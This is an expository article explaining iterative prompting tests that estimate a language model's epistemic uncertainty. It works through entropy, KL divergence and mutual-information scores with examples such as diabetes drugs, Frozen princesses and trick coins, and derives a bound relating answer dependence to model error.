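# Iterative prompting tests for epistemic uncertainty in language models

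## What does it mean for a language model not to know, and why can its answers hide it?

Iterative prompting tests estimate whether a language model lacks the knowledge to answer a question. The tester asks a question, writes a possible answer into the prompt, and asks the same question again. The tester takes a large shift in the model's next answer as a sign of ignorance, and little or no shift as a sign of knowledge. Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij, György and Szepesvári introduced the test that gives the family its name in 2024. Two other groups published related tests that year. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues worked with the next word of a text instead of a whole answer. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues trained a model so that the shift could be validly interpreted this way.

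People want such tests because language models produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones. The obvious check is to ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. This works fairly well when the question has one right answer. When it has several, the answers may vary because the model is guessing or because it has learned all of them, and the answers alone don't show which.

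### A model as a distribution over answers

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software running the model picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each question therefore has a probability distribution over answers, and each run samples one answer from it.

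Many of these answers differ only in wording. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) put two answers in the same semantic class if each logically implies the other in the context of the question. A small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another sorts the answers. When the researchers labelled 300 generated answers by hand, the sorting was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its answers.

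Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution p over answers y,

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y).

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when K answers are equally likely. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping wordings by meaning with the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats. Merging the two Paris answers into one class with probability 0.9 lowers it to 0.33 nats. Entropy after this grouping is called semantic entropy. From here on, "answer" means a semantic class, a group of wordings with the same meaning.

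### Two kinds of uncertainty

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, contrast two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one correct answer, insulin, and a well-informed model should put all its probability on that answer. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several plausible answers, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors, and a well-informed model should spread its probability over them, though not equally. They focus on questions that stay open however precisely the user phrases them. Vague questions are a separate problem, since asking the user what they meant can often resolve them.

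To measure how far a model falls short on the type 2 question, we need to compare it with the true answer distribution, q, which is how often each answer would come from the process the model ought to match. This distribution is rarely available. Tomov and colleagues estimate it for factual questions by counting the English Wikipedia passages that support each answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so q gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33, and its entropy is 0.63 nats.

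The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution p is from q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)].

A model's KL divergence from the Wikipedia distribution is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the model answers Elsa and Anna half the time each, the divergence is small, at 0.06 nats.

The two quantities add up to a third one, the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p(y) when the answers y come from q. It is the penalty a forecaster pays for assigning probabilities p to events that follow q, and ordinary language-model training works by pushing it down. Replacing ln p(y) with ln q(y) − ln [q(y)/p(y)] splits it in two:

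CE(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

For the model that splits evenly between Elsa and Anna, the cross-entropy of 0.69 is the sum of H(q), 0.63, and KL(q‖p), 0.06. Tomov and colleagues take H(q) as the aleatoric uncertainty, the spread in the true answers, which no model can remove. They take KL(q‖p) as the epistemic uncertainty, the model's error, which better training could in principle remove. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the names to the Latin *alea*, a roll of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

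"Not knowing" then means being far from q, so a model can fail to know even when all its answers are correct. A model that says Elsa 95% of the time and Anna 5% is always correct, and its low entropy of 0.20 nats makes it look certain. Yet its epistemic uncertainty is 0.39 nats, more than six times that of the model that splits evenly. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants the name of a princess. It matters more to someone who needs the range of options in the right proportions, as a patient choosing among type 2 diabetes drugs might.

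### Why the answers alone cannot tell

When a question has a single correct answer, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the epistemic uncertainty reduces to −ln p(correct answer). A model that spreads its probability over several answers must then have some epistemic uncertainty, because it gives less probability to the correct one. Tomov and colleagues use this to derive a guaranteed minimum. If a model divides its probability between two answers and its entropy is at least 0.5 nats, neither answer can have a probability above about 0.80, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.80, or 0.22 nats. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because a model can be confidently wrong, but it does imply it with high probability for a model whose average loss is small. These results are enough to explain why semantic entropy does well on trivia questions.

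The guarantee no longer holds when a question can have several valid answers. A model that answers the type 1 question with insulin half the time and cortisol half the time is guessing between a right answer and a wrong one, and its epistemic uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that gives each of two equally good answers half the time has no epistemic uncertainty, but its entropy is also 0.69 nats, because the two distributions are identical apart from the labels on the answers.

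A model may give a reply a low probability even when it knows the answer. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a model is asked about digit 5641 of π. The reply "That is 7" may have a low probability because the model has not learned the digit, or because there are many other reasonable things to say, such as that the digit is odd. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an evaluation of uncertainty scores, Gemma 3 12B's correct answers to multi-answer questions received higher uncertainty scores than its correct answers to single-answer ones, so their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers.

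Tomov and colleagues prove that no statistic computed only from a model's answer distribution, including entropy, can determine the model's epistemic uncertainty. Their Proposition 3.3 covers any distribution p over K ≥ 2 answers and any function f of p. For every such p, there is one possible truth under which the model's epistemic uncertainty is zero and another under which it is at least ln K. Since p is the same in both cases, f(p) is the same too.

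The proof has two cases. In the favourable case, the truth is p itself, so the KL divergence is zero. In the unfavourable case, the only correct answer is the one to which the model gives the least probability, so the epistemic uncertainty is −ln of that probability. The smallest of K probabilities is at most 1/K, so the uncertainty is at least ln K, which is 1.39 nats for four possible answers.

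The proof establishes that both truths are possible, but not how often each occurs. A good model will rarely get a question whose only right answer is the one it ranks last. The obstacle is that the tester usually doesn't know how many valid answers a question has. Ambiguity alone would not be a problem, as Tomov and colleagues point out. If the tester knew that all K answers were equally valid, they could compute the model's error exactly from p, and *low* entropy would be the warning sign.

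Polling several models and measuring how much they disagree, a standard remedy in other parts of machine learning, doesn't help either. Another of the paper's examples of an open question is "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", where the Wikipedia counts give heat 0.35, fuel 0.36 and oxygen 0.29. Suppose three models are each certain of a different answer. They disagree as much as possible, yet their average gives each answer one third, which is within 0.01 nats of the true distribution. Proposition 3.4 in the same paper generalises this by showing that, however much the models disagree, there is a possible true distribution that their average matches exactly.

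### What a second answer adds

The proposition limits what anyone can learn from the distribution of one answer, but it does not cover how the distribution of a second answer depends on the first. That dependence carries extra information, as a coin example shows. Johnson and colleagues consider a predictor that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads. The coin may be fair and the predictor may have learned this, in which case no forecast could be better. Or the predictor may be unable to distinguish between two coins with opposite biases, and 50% is the average over them. In the extreme case, one coin always lands heads and the other always lands tails.

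Before any flip, the two predictors are indistinguishable. Now show each of them one flip, which lands heads. The fair-coin predictor has no reason to change and stays at 50%. The trick-coin predictor can now rule out the tails-only coin and should move to 100%. The difference is already present in the probabilities they give to pairs of flips:

| Predictor | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
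|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trick coin, side unknown | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Mutual information puts a number on the dependence. For two answers Y₁ and Y₂ it is

I(Y₁; Y₂) = Σ p(y₁, y₂) ln [p(y₁, y₂) / (p(y₁) p(y₂))],

where the sum runs over all pairs. It is zero when the answers are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other. For the fair coin every pair has probability 0.25, exactly 0.5 × 0.5, so every logarithm is zero. For the trick coin the two possible pairs each contribute 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25), which comes to 0.69 nats. That is also the trick-coin predictor's true error: if the coin in fact always lands heads, the epistemic uncertainty of a 50% forecast is −ln 0.5, the same 0.69.

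Such a clean match depends on the coins being extreme. Suppose instead that one coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. After seeing heads, the predictor should raise its probability of heads on the next flip only from 50% to 68%. The mutual information between two flips is 0.07 nats, less than the true error of 0.19 nats, because one flip reveals only part of what the predictor is missing.

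Research on prediction in general used this contrast before anyone applied it to language models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, observe that averaging over hypotheses, such as possible biases of a coin, produces a single forecast that no longer separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, compare two agents that both give tails a probability of one third. The first treats the coin as having a known, fixed bias, while the second assumes it always lands on the same side but doesn't know which. The first therefore gives three tails in a row a probability of 1/27, and the second gives it 1/3. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, make the same argument about a drawing that a network labels "rabbit" or "duck" with equal probability. If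 people are evenly divided over the drawing, learning one person's label should not change the forecast for the next person's, but if the network merely lacks data, one label should settle it.

The trick coin also shows how definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that knows an event's probability is either 0 or 1, but not which. Researchers who equate epistemic uncertainty with disagreement among the remaining hypotheses call this the maximum possible. Researchers who count the remaining hypotheses call it close to zero, since only two are left. The term "reducible" is also ambiguous. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) contains a proof that some uncertainty remains after any amount of data of the kind a model meets in use, but can be removed by a single observation obtained in another way.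 Measuring error as a KL divergence from a fixed q avoids both disputes, but requires specifying q.

The trick-coin predictor has good reason to change its forecast after seeing a flip, because the flip came from the real coin. A language model in an iterative prompting test usually has no such evidence. In the version by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, as later papers describe it, the model itself produced the answer in the prompt. The test therefore depends on the model responding to that answer much as the predictor responds to a real flip.

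## How does the iterative prompting test work, step by step?

*ZigZag* (Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to ordinary neural networks, such as image classifiers, two years before the test appeared. The method widens a network's first layer so that it accepts a possible answer as an extra input. During training, the network receives each example x twice, once with zeros in the extra slot and once with the correct answer y, and learns to output y both times. For a new input, y is unknown, so the network runs first with zeros in the slot to produce y₀, then with y₀ in the slot to produce y₁. The uncertainty score is the distance between y₀ and y₁.

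If y₀ is correct, the second run resembles the training examples, and y₁ should be close to y₀. If y₀ is wrong, the network receives a pair that was not in its training data, and networks tend to give arbitrary outputs for unfamiliar inputs. On held-out images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, the score correlated above 0.9 with the network's true error.

Johnson and colleagues note that this method assumes the input determines the right answer, with no aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose people are evenly divided on the rabbit-or-duck drawing and a network has learned this perfectly. Its first output is half rabbit and half duck. The extra slot never held such a mixture in training, so the second output could be anything and the score could be large. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025), which Durasov co-wrote, credits ZigZag with the technique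 of running a model twice but describes its support as empirical, with little theory.

Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied the two-step procedure to language models. They designed their test for questions with several valid answers, and it needs no retraining because an answer can be included in the prompt. The description below follows *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025), which restates the method to adapt it to computer programs.

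### Collecting the probabilities

The tester asks the model the question n times and records the answers X₁, …, Xₙ, along with the probability μ(Xⱼ) that the model gave each one. For each answer Xᵢ, the tester then writes a new prompt containing the question and Xᵢ, and records the probability μ(Xⱼ | Xᵢ) that the model gives to every answer Xⱼ in the sample under that prompt. This produces n² conditional probabilities.

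Tomov and colleagues, who included the test in their evaluation of uncertainty scores, published the prompt they used. It begins with a sentence of the form "A possible answer to the question … is …", filled in with the question and one sampled answer. It then repeats the question and leaves a space for the model's reply. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the answer is right or where it came from. They had also rephrased their questions to request a single answer, so that a question about the essential components of the fire triangle became a question about one of them. Otherwise, a model could list all three components in one reply, and a reader couldn't tell from it how the model divides its probability among them.

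The test uses teacher forcing to get the conditional probabilities. The software feeds the model the chosen answer one token at a time, instead of letting it generate a reply, and records the probability the model assigns to each successive token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, even if the model would almost never produce it under that prompt.

Take again the model that guesses between insulin and cortisol when asked which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks. Suppose the sample contains three distinct wordings, with these probabilities:

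| Wording | No answer in the prompt | "Insulin" in the prompt | "Cortisol" in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Insulin" | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| "It is insulin" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "Cortisol" | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The totals fall short of 1 because the model gives some probability to replies that never turned up in the sample.

### Grouping and normalising

The tester next sorts the wordings into semantic classes and adds up the probabilities within each class. For classes i and t,

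w₁(i) = Σ μ(Xⱼ), over the answers Xⱼ in class i,

w₂(t | i) = Σ μ(Xⱼ | Xᵢ), over the answers Xⱼ in class t.

In the second sum, Xᵢ stands for class i in the prompt. Each prompt contains only one wording, so an implementation has to either use one wording to represent the class or average over its wordings. In the example, the insulin class has probability 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 with no answer in the prompt, 0.72 with "Insulin" and 0.09 with "Cortisol".

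Researchers have used different rules to group answers. According to Sharma and David, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues used an F1 score that measures how many tokens two answers share. Tomov and colleagues used a model that judges whether each answer implies the other, as Kuhn and colleagues did for semantic entropy. Sharma and David group two programs together if a checking tool finds no input on which they behave differently.

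Skipping this step would distort the score. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half. If it tends to repeat whichever phrasing is in the prompt, the two phrasings depend strongly on each other, and a tester who counted them as separate answers would wrongly conclude that the model had high epistemic uncertainty. Grouping them into a single class removes the dependence.

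Each distinct wording should also enter the sum only once. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and ten samples contain eight copies of the first and two of the second. Adding up the probabilities of all ten samples gives 6.4 against 0.4, or 94% against 6%. This overweights the likelier answer, because it appears more often and each copy also has a larger probability. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) write their version of the score as a sum over unique outputs in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

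Then the tester rescales the class totals so that they add up to 1:

p₁(i) = w₁(i) / Σₛ w₁(s),

p₂(t | i) = w₂(t | i) / Σₛ w₂(s | i).

Here s runs over all the classes in the sample. In the example, 0.45 and 0.45 become 0.5 and 0.5. With "Insulin" in the prompt, 0.72 and 0.08 become 0.9 and 0.1. With "Cortisol" in the prompt, 0.09 and 0.81 become 0.1 and 0.9.

Because of the rescaling, the test considers only answers that appeared in the original sample. Adding "Insulin" to the prompt lowered the total probability of the three wordings from 0.90 to 0.80, so a tenth of the model's probability moved to replies outside the table. Dividing by the total removes this shift from the score. If a hint pushed a model towards a new answer but left the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged, the score would not change.

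### Computing the score

The tester now builds two distributions over pairs of answers. One of them, the pseudo-joint distribution, multiplies the probability of a first answer by the probability of a second answer given the first:

J(i, t) = p₁(i) · p₂(t | i).

It is only "pseudo" because the model never gives two answers together. The tester assembles the pairs from separate prompts. (Sharma and David use the name for the other distribution.) The second distribution keeps the overall frequencies of first and second answers but removes any link between them:

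M(i, t) = p₁(i) · Σₛ p₁(s) p₂(t | s).

The sum is the probability of t as the second answer, averaged over all possible first answers. M is therefore the product of the marginals, which are the separate distributions of the first and second answers.

The score is the mutual information between the two answers, with two small constants, γ₁ and γ₂, added for numerical stability:

I = Σ J(i, t) · ln [(J(i, t) + γ₁) / (M(i, t) + γ₂)],

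where the sum runs over all pairs of classes. With both constants at zero, as Kang and colleagues write it, this is the KL divergence of the pseudo-joint distribution from the product of its marginals. Unlike epistemic uncertainty, it involves no true answer distribution: both J and M come entirely from the model.

The constants are meant for pairs whose probability is zero, for which the logarithm is undefined. Sharma and David set them to zero, following Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, and Tomov and colleagues set both to 10⁻⁹, which is too small to affect any ordinary term. Larger or unequal values would distort the result. For example, with γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 0.05, two independent answers that each have a probability of 0.5 would score −0.18 nats, although mutual information is never negative.

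For the hormone question, J gives 0.45 to each of the two matching pairs (insulin then insulin, cortisol then cortisol) and 0.05 to each of the two mixed pairs. Each answer comes first half the time and second half the time, so M gives 0.25 to every pair. Leaving out the constants,

I = 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

Subtracting one entropy from another gives the same number. When the first answer is unknown, the second has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. With the first answer in the prompt, the second splits 0.9 to 0.1, and its entropy is 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is how much the first answer reduces the uncertainty about the second.

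### Copying, ignoring and avoiding

Now suppose a model is asked to name one princess in *Frozen* and answers Elsa half the time and Anna half the time. Its semantic entropy is 0.693 nats, the same as for the hormone question, although here the model isn't guessing. If putting either name in the prompt has no effect, each answer keeps its probability of 0.5. Every pair then has a probability of 0.25 in both J and M, so each logarithm is ln 1 and the score is 0. The test's designers wanted this result because it lets the score distinguish the two questions, which entropy can't do.

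A third possible response is to avoid the answer mentioned in the prompt. If the prompt mentions Elsa as a possible answer, a model asked to name one princess from *Frozen* might treat Elsa as taken and offer Anna. Suppose that mentioning either name lowers that name's probability from 0.5 to 0.1. The model's knowledge of *Frozen* is unchanged, but the two answers in a pair now depend on each other.

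| Effect of an answer in the prompt | Each matching pair | Each mixed pair | Semantic entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises its probability to 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Leaves it at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Lowers it to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.693 | 0.368 |

A tester can't tell from the score alone whether the model copied a suggested answer or avoided it, because mutual information ignores the direction of the dependence. Swapping the matching and mixed pairs leaves the score unchanged.

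A signed measure would distinguish the copying model from the avoiding one. Foglia and colleagues work with models that predict numbers, and use the covariance between the first and second predictions, which is positive when the two move together and negative when they move in opposite directions. If Elsa counts as 1 and Anna as 0, the covariance is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 for the copying model and 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20 for the avoiding one. However, they use the absolute value as their indicator of uncertainty, which discards the sign.

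The score also doesn't increase in proportion to the effect. An answer whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.020 nats, and a rise to 0.7 adds 0.082. The score reaches its maximum of 0.693 when the model always repeats the answer in the prompt. A moderate amount of copying can therefore barely raise the score, while a few more percentage points near the top of the scale raise it a lot.

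### What the score leaves out

The score depends on whether different answers in the prompt have different effects, not on whether the second answer differs from the first. Suppose the model answers Anna 90% of the time after either princess is mentioned. Its answers have shifted far from an even split, but the shift is the same whichever name is in the prompt. Elsa then Anna has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in J, and also in M, because Anna's average probability as a second answer is 0.9. The other three pairs also have the same probability in J as in M, so the score is 0. ZigZag, which measures the distance between the first output and the second, would register a large change.

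This has a practical advantage because the first and second prompts often differ in more than the extra answer. For models without instruction training, Tomov and colleagues drew the first answers with a prompt that contained four solved examples, such as naming a planet with rings. Their printed prompt for the second answers has none. The average inside M cancels the effect of this difference on the second answers if the effect is the same whichever answer is in the prompt. Otherwise, some of it remains in the score.

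The score also can't exceed the semantic entropy, which is 0.693 nats in the example, because the first answer can't reveal more about the second than its own entropy. A model that puts all its probability on one class therefore always scores 0. Sharma and David illustrate this with three programs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that do the same thing in slightly different code. They form one class, so J and M both equal 1 and the score is ln 1 = 0. Those programs were correct, but three equivalent but incorrect programs would also have scored 0. Compared with semantic entropy, the test can only remove false alarms, not catch confident errors that entropy misses.

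### From a score to a decision

The tester picks a threshold, and the system abstains, or declines to answer, whenever the score is higher. With a threshold of 0.2 nats, the system would abstain on the hormone question. It would answer the princess question if the model ignored the hint, but abstain if the model avoided the name in the prompt. The decision applies to the whole question because the mutual information combines all the answers into one number and doesn't indicate which of them is wrong.

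The formula doesn't supply a threshold, so the tester has to choose one using questions whose answers are already known. Sharma and David did this for their entropy-based scores. They chose the value that best separated correct programs from incorrect ones on half of the problems, checked it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Most of the model's programs were incorrect, so a rule that rejected everything would have looked accurate. To avoid this, they discarded some of the incorrect programs at random before choosing the threshold.

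A threshold from one setting may not suit another. The highest possible score is ln K for K candidate answers, which is 2.30 nats for ten answers and 0.69 for two. The wording of the prompt, the number of samples and the rule for grouping answers can also change the scores.

### Cost and access

The model generates n answers and then scores about n² continuations, one for each combination of an answer in the prompt and an answer after it. Tomov and colleagues used 10 samples, which means 100 scored continuations per question. They used 30 samples for semantic entropy, which needs no second round. With 30 samples, the iterative prompting test would have required 900 scored continuations. Sharma and David generated 5 programs per problem. Scoring takes less computation than generating, because one pass through the model gives the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Grouping the answers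 adds more computation, since ten distinct answers make 45 pairs, and checking whether each answer in a pair implies the other takes 90 runs of the smaller model.

The same construction works for longer chains, in which the prompt holds several earlier answers, but the amount of computation rises quickly. With 10 samples, extending the chain from two answers to three adds 1,000 scored continuations.

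Long answers also cause a numerical problem. Sharma and David's programs averaged around 200 tokens, and multiplying that many token probabilities gives a tiny number. One program had a log-probability of −850, or a probability of about 10⁻³⁶⁹. That is too small for the standard 64-bit number format, so the software rounds it to zero. If this happens to every answer, normalising means dividing zero by zero, and the stabilising constants are added too late to prevent this. Sharma and David got no usable scores until they corrected for length.

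The correction divides the log-probability of each program by its number of tokens, and by a further constant, before converting it back to a probability. This keeps the numbers in range, but the pseudo-joint distribution then reflects how predictable each program is per token rather than how likely the model is to write it. For example, a 200-token program with a log-probability of −585 is about 10¹⁷ times as likely under the model as one of the same length with a log-probability of −624. After the correction, with the further constant at 1, they get 0.054 and 0.044. Answers of one or two words hardly need the correction.

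The test also requires token probabilities, both for text the model generates and for text the tester supplies. Anyone who runs an open model can read them directly, but commercial services may withhold them. Sharma and David reported in 2025 that OpenAI's latest models did not provide the probabilities they needed, so they used the older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct alongside an open model from Salesforce. They tried giving every sampled program equal weight when computing semantic entropy, but not when computing mutual information, because the test relies on the model's own probabilities to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

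Kang and colleagues nevertheless classify the method as "black-box", by which they mean that it needs only a model's text output. That would fit a variant in which the tester asks for many replies under each prompt and counts how often each answer appears. With small samples, these counts are only rough estimates of the model's probabilities. In the hormone example, "Cortisol" has a probability of 0.08 when "Insulin" is in the prompt, so ten replies would not include it 43% of the time. Random differences between batches of replies would also make independent answers look slightly dependent, which would push the score above zero even when the hint has no effect on the model.

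## Why does dependence between answers put a lower bound on the model's error?

The iterative prompting score uses only the model's own probabilities, yet a high score can show that some of them are wrong. When two people answer the same question without conferring, their answers are independent. The tester knows this even without knowing how often people would say insulin or cortisol. If the model's paired answers are dependent, its probabilities must therefore differ from the true ones, whatever those are. The mutual information between the paired answers sets a minimum on the size of the difference.

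### The derivation

Let q be the true answer distribution. Two independent true answers i and t then have the probability q(i) · q(t), and q×q denotes this distribution over pairs. Let J be the pseudo-joint distribution, and let J₁ and J₂ be the overall distributions of its first and second answers. The KL divergence of J from the truth, called the pair gap here, is

KL(J ‖ q×q) = Σ J(i, t) ln [J(i, t) / (q(i) q(t))].

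Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by J₁(i) J₂(t) splits the logarithm into three:

ln [J(i, t) / (J₁(i) J₂(t))] + ln [J₁(i) / q(i)] + ln [J₂(t) / q(t)].

Averaged over J, the first logarithm gives the mutual information, I. The second involves only the first answer, so its average is KL(J₁‖q), and in the same way the third gives KL(J₂‖q). Therefore

KL(J ‖ q×q) = I + KL(J₁ ‖ q) + KL(J₂ ‖ q).

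A KL divergence is never negative, so the pair gap is at least I. The pair gap equals I when J₁ and J₂ both match q.

The identity holds for any distribution in place of q, even a different one for each answer. So of all the pair distributions with independent answers, the product of J₁ and J₂ is the nearest to J, at a distance of I. The true distribution also has independent answers, so it is at least I away from J.

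The model that guesses evenly between insulin and cortisol gives an answer a probability of 0.9 once it is in the prompt. Suppose the distribution of true answers, q, is 99% insulin and 1% cortisol because a few people are mistaken. J₁ and J₂ are both even splits, so each diverges from q by 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.61 nats. Adding the mutual information of 0.368 gives a pair gap of 3.60 nats, so the score accounts for about a tenth of the gap.

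A model that answers cortisol whatever the prompt contains is much further from the truth but scores better. It gives the pair cortisol–cortisol a probability of 1, while the true probability is 0.0001, so the gap is ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats. Its score is 0, as it is for any model that never varies its answer. The table compares these two models with two that answer the princess question, assuming the truth there is an even split between Elsa and Anna.

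| Model | Score | KL(J₁‖q) | KL(J₂‖q) | Pair gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the hormone, copies the prompt | 0.368 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 3.60 |
| Always says cortisol | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 9.21 |
| Names a princess, copies the prompt | 0.368 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Names a princess, ignores the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A high score therefore proves that J is wrong, while a score of 0 is compatible with a gap of any size, including none.

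### More than two answers

The identity extends to longer chains. Cook (2025), in *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, proves that for any number k of answers, the gap between their joint distribution and k independent draws from q is

C + KL(J₁ ‖ q) + … + KL(Jₖ ‖ q).

C is the total correlation, the sum of the answers' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole chain. For two answers, it is their mutual information. Adding an answer never lowers C, because C grows by the mutual information between the new answer and all the earlier ones.

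More answers can reveal errors that two answers mostly hide. The predictor in the earlier example cannot distinguish a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that lands heads 20% of the time. Suppose the coin is the 80% one.

| Flips | Lower bound (total correlation) | Actual gap | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.28 | 3.51 | 36% |

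The share rises with more flips but levels off at about 46%. The rest of the gap comes from the wrong forecast for each individual flip, which the total correlation doesn't include.

### Are the true answers independent?

Whether the two true answers are independent depends on how they are produced. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking two randomly chosen experts to label the same input. The experts' answers are independent given the input but, like flips of the trick coin, may be dependent given only what the model can tell about the input.

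Sometimes both answers depend on information that the question leaves out. If someone asks two people in the same room what time it is, their replies will agree, although the question alone doesn't determine them. A model that predicts such pairs perfectly would give them high mutual information, which the bound would wrongly count as error. The tester can avoid this by treating the moment of asking as part of the question. There is then one correct answer, and a model without a clock lacks that knowledge. Alternatively, the tester can draw the two answers on separate occasions, which makes them independent and the spread over times aleatoric.

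This is an instance of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's general point that whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the setting. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), also discusses this point. Two classes that overlap when a model is given one feature may separate when it is given a second, so uncertainty that was aleatoric in the first setting can become epistemic in the second. For the bound to apply, the tester must fix the setting before calling dependence an error.

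### Is the second reply a forecast?

The identity holds for any distribution J, even one that a tester assembles from unrelated prompts. But interpreting J as the model's prediction about pairs of true answers needs justification. It requires that the model's reply to a prompt containing "insulin" be what the model would predict for a second true answer, given that the first was insulin.

Nothing in an ordinary prompt asks for this. A model might take the inserted answer as a hint and repeat it, or it might avoid it, as in the princess example. In both cases J differs from q×q, so the bound holds, but the error may lie only in how the model handles prompts that contain an inserted answer.

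Tomov and colleagues explain the test differently, saying that a model that is certain is less likely to change its answer when the prompt contains a wrong one. The bound instead concerns learning from a true answer. They consider the test's assumptions about language models unrealistic and cite research on what models do when a prompt contradicts their knowledge. Johnson and colleagues try to make the forecast reading correct by training on pairs of true answers.

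A tester can partly check the reading without knowing q. Johnson and colleagues show that a calibrated pair predictor, one whose probabilities match how often pairs of answers occur, must satisfy two conditions:

- It gives a pair the same probability in either order.
- The table of differences between its pair probabilities and the products of the separate ones must be positive semidefinite. One consequence is that the model can't give any matching pair less probability than it would have if the answers were independent.

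The model that avoids the princess named in the prompt fails the second condition, because Elsa–Elsa has probability 0.05 in J but would have 0.25 under independence. It has the same score as the copying model, but checking the matching pairs would show that this score can't come from a sound forecaster who lacks knowledge.

The order condition can reveal errors that the score misses. The model that answers Anna 90% of the time after either name scores 0, but J₁ is an even split and J₂ is 10% to 90%, so they can't both equal q. The two divergences add up to at least 0.20 nats for any q, and the minimum is at the midpoint, 30% to 70%. The pair distribution is wrong even if the prompt format is the only cause.

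### Right about one answer, wrong about two

Even when both premises hold, the bound applies to the model's error on pairs of answers. A model can have exactly the right distribution for a single answer and still get a high score, as the copying model does on the princess question.

Drawing balls from a bag without replacement has the same structure, and Cook uses it to check the theorem numerically. One case has two draws from a bag that holds three balls of one kind and two of another. Each draw, on its own, has a 0.6 probability of giving the first kind. The draws are dependent because removing a ball changes what is left, and their mutual information is 0.032 nats. Someone who assumed replacement would assign the correct probabilities to each draw but the wrong probabilities to pairs of draws.

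The three models that are each certain of a different component of the fire triangle give an extreme case. Suppose the true probabilities of heat, fuel and oxygen are one third each, and a program picks one of the models at random and asks it the question twice. The two answers always agree, so each matching pair has a probability of one third, and the mutual information is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers. Yet each answer taken alone has the true probabilities, one third each for heat, fuel and oxygen.

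This is consistent with the bound. The true probability of heat followed by fuel is 1/9, but the software never produces that pair, so its pair gap is 1.10 nats. Proposition 3.4 by Tomov and colleagues concerns the error in a single answer, which is zero here. It holds for any set of models because an average of distributions is also a distribution, and so could be the truth. The software works for a user who wants one component, but if a user asks twice to find out what else might be essential, the second answer only repeats the first.

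### Comparison with disagreement between parameters

A more established measure of epistemic uncertainty also uses mutual information, but between an answer and the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The Bayesian approach doesn't settle on a single set of parameters θ. It keeps a probability distribution over the sets that fit the training data. Kang and colleagues give the usual decomposition, in which the entropy of the averaged prediction is the sum of two parts:

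H(Y) = average over θ of H(Y | θ) + I(Y; θ).

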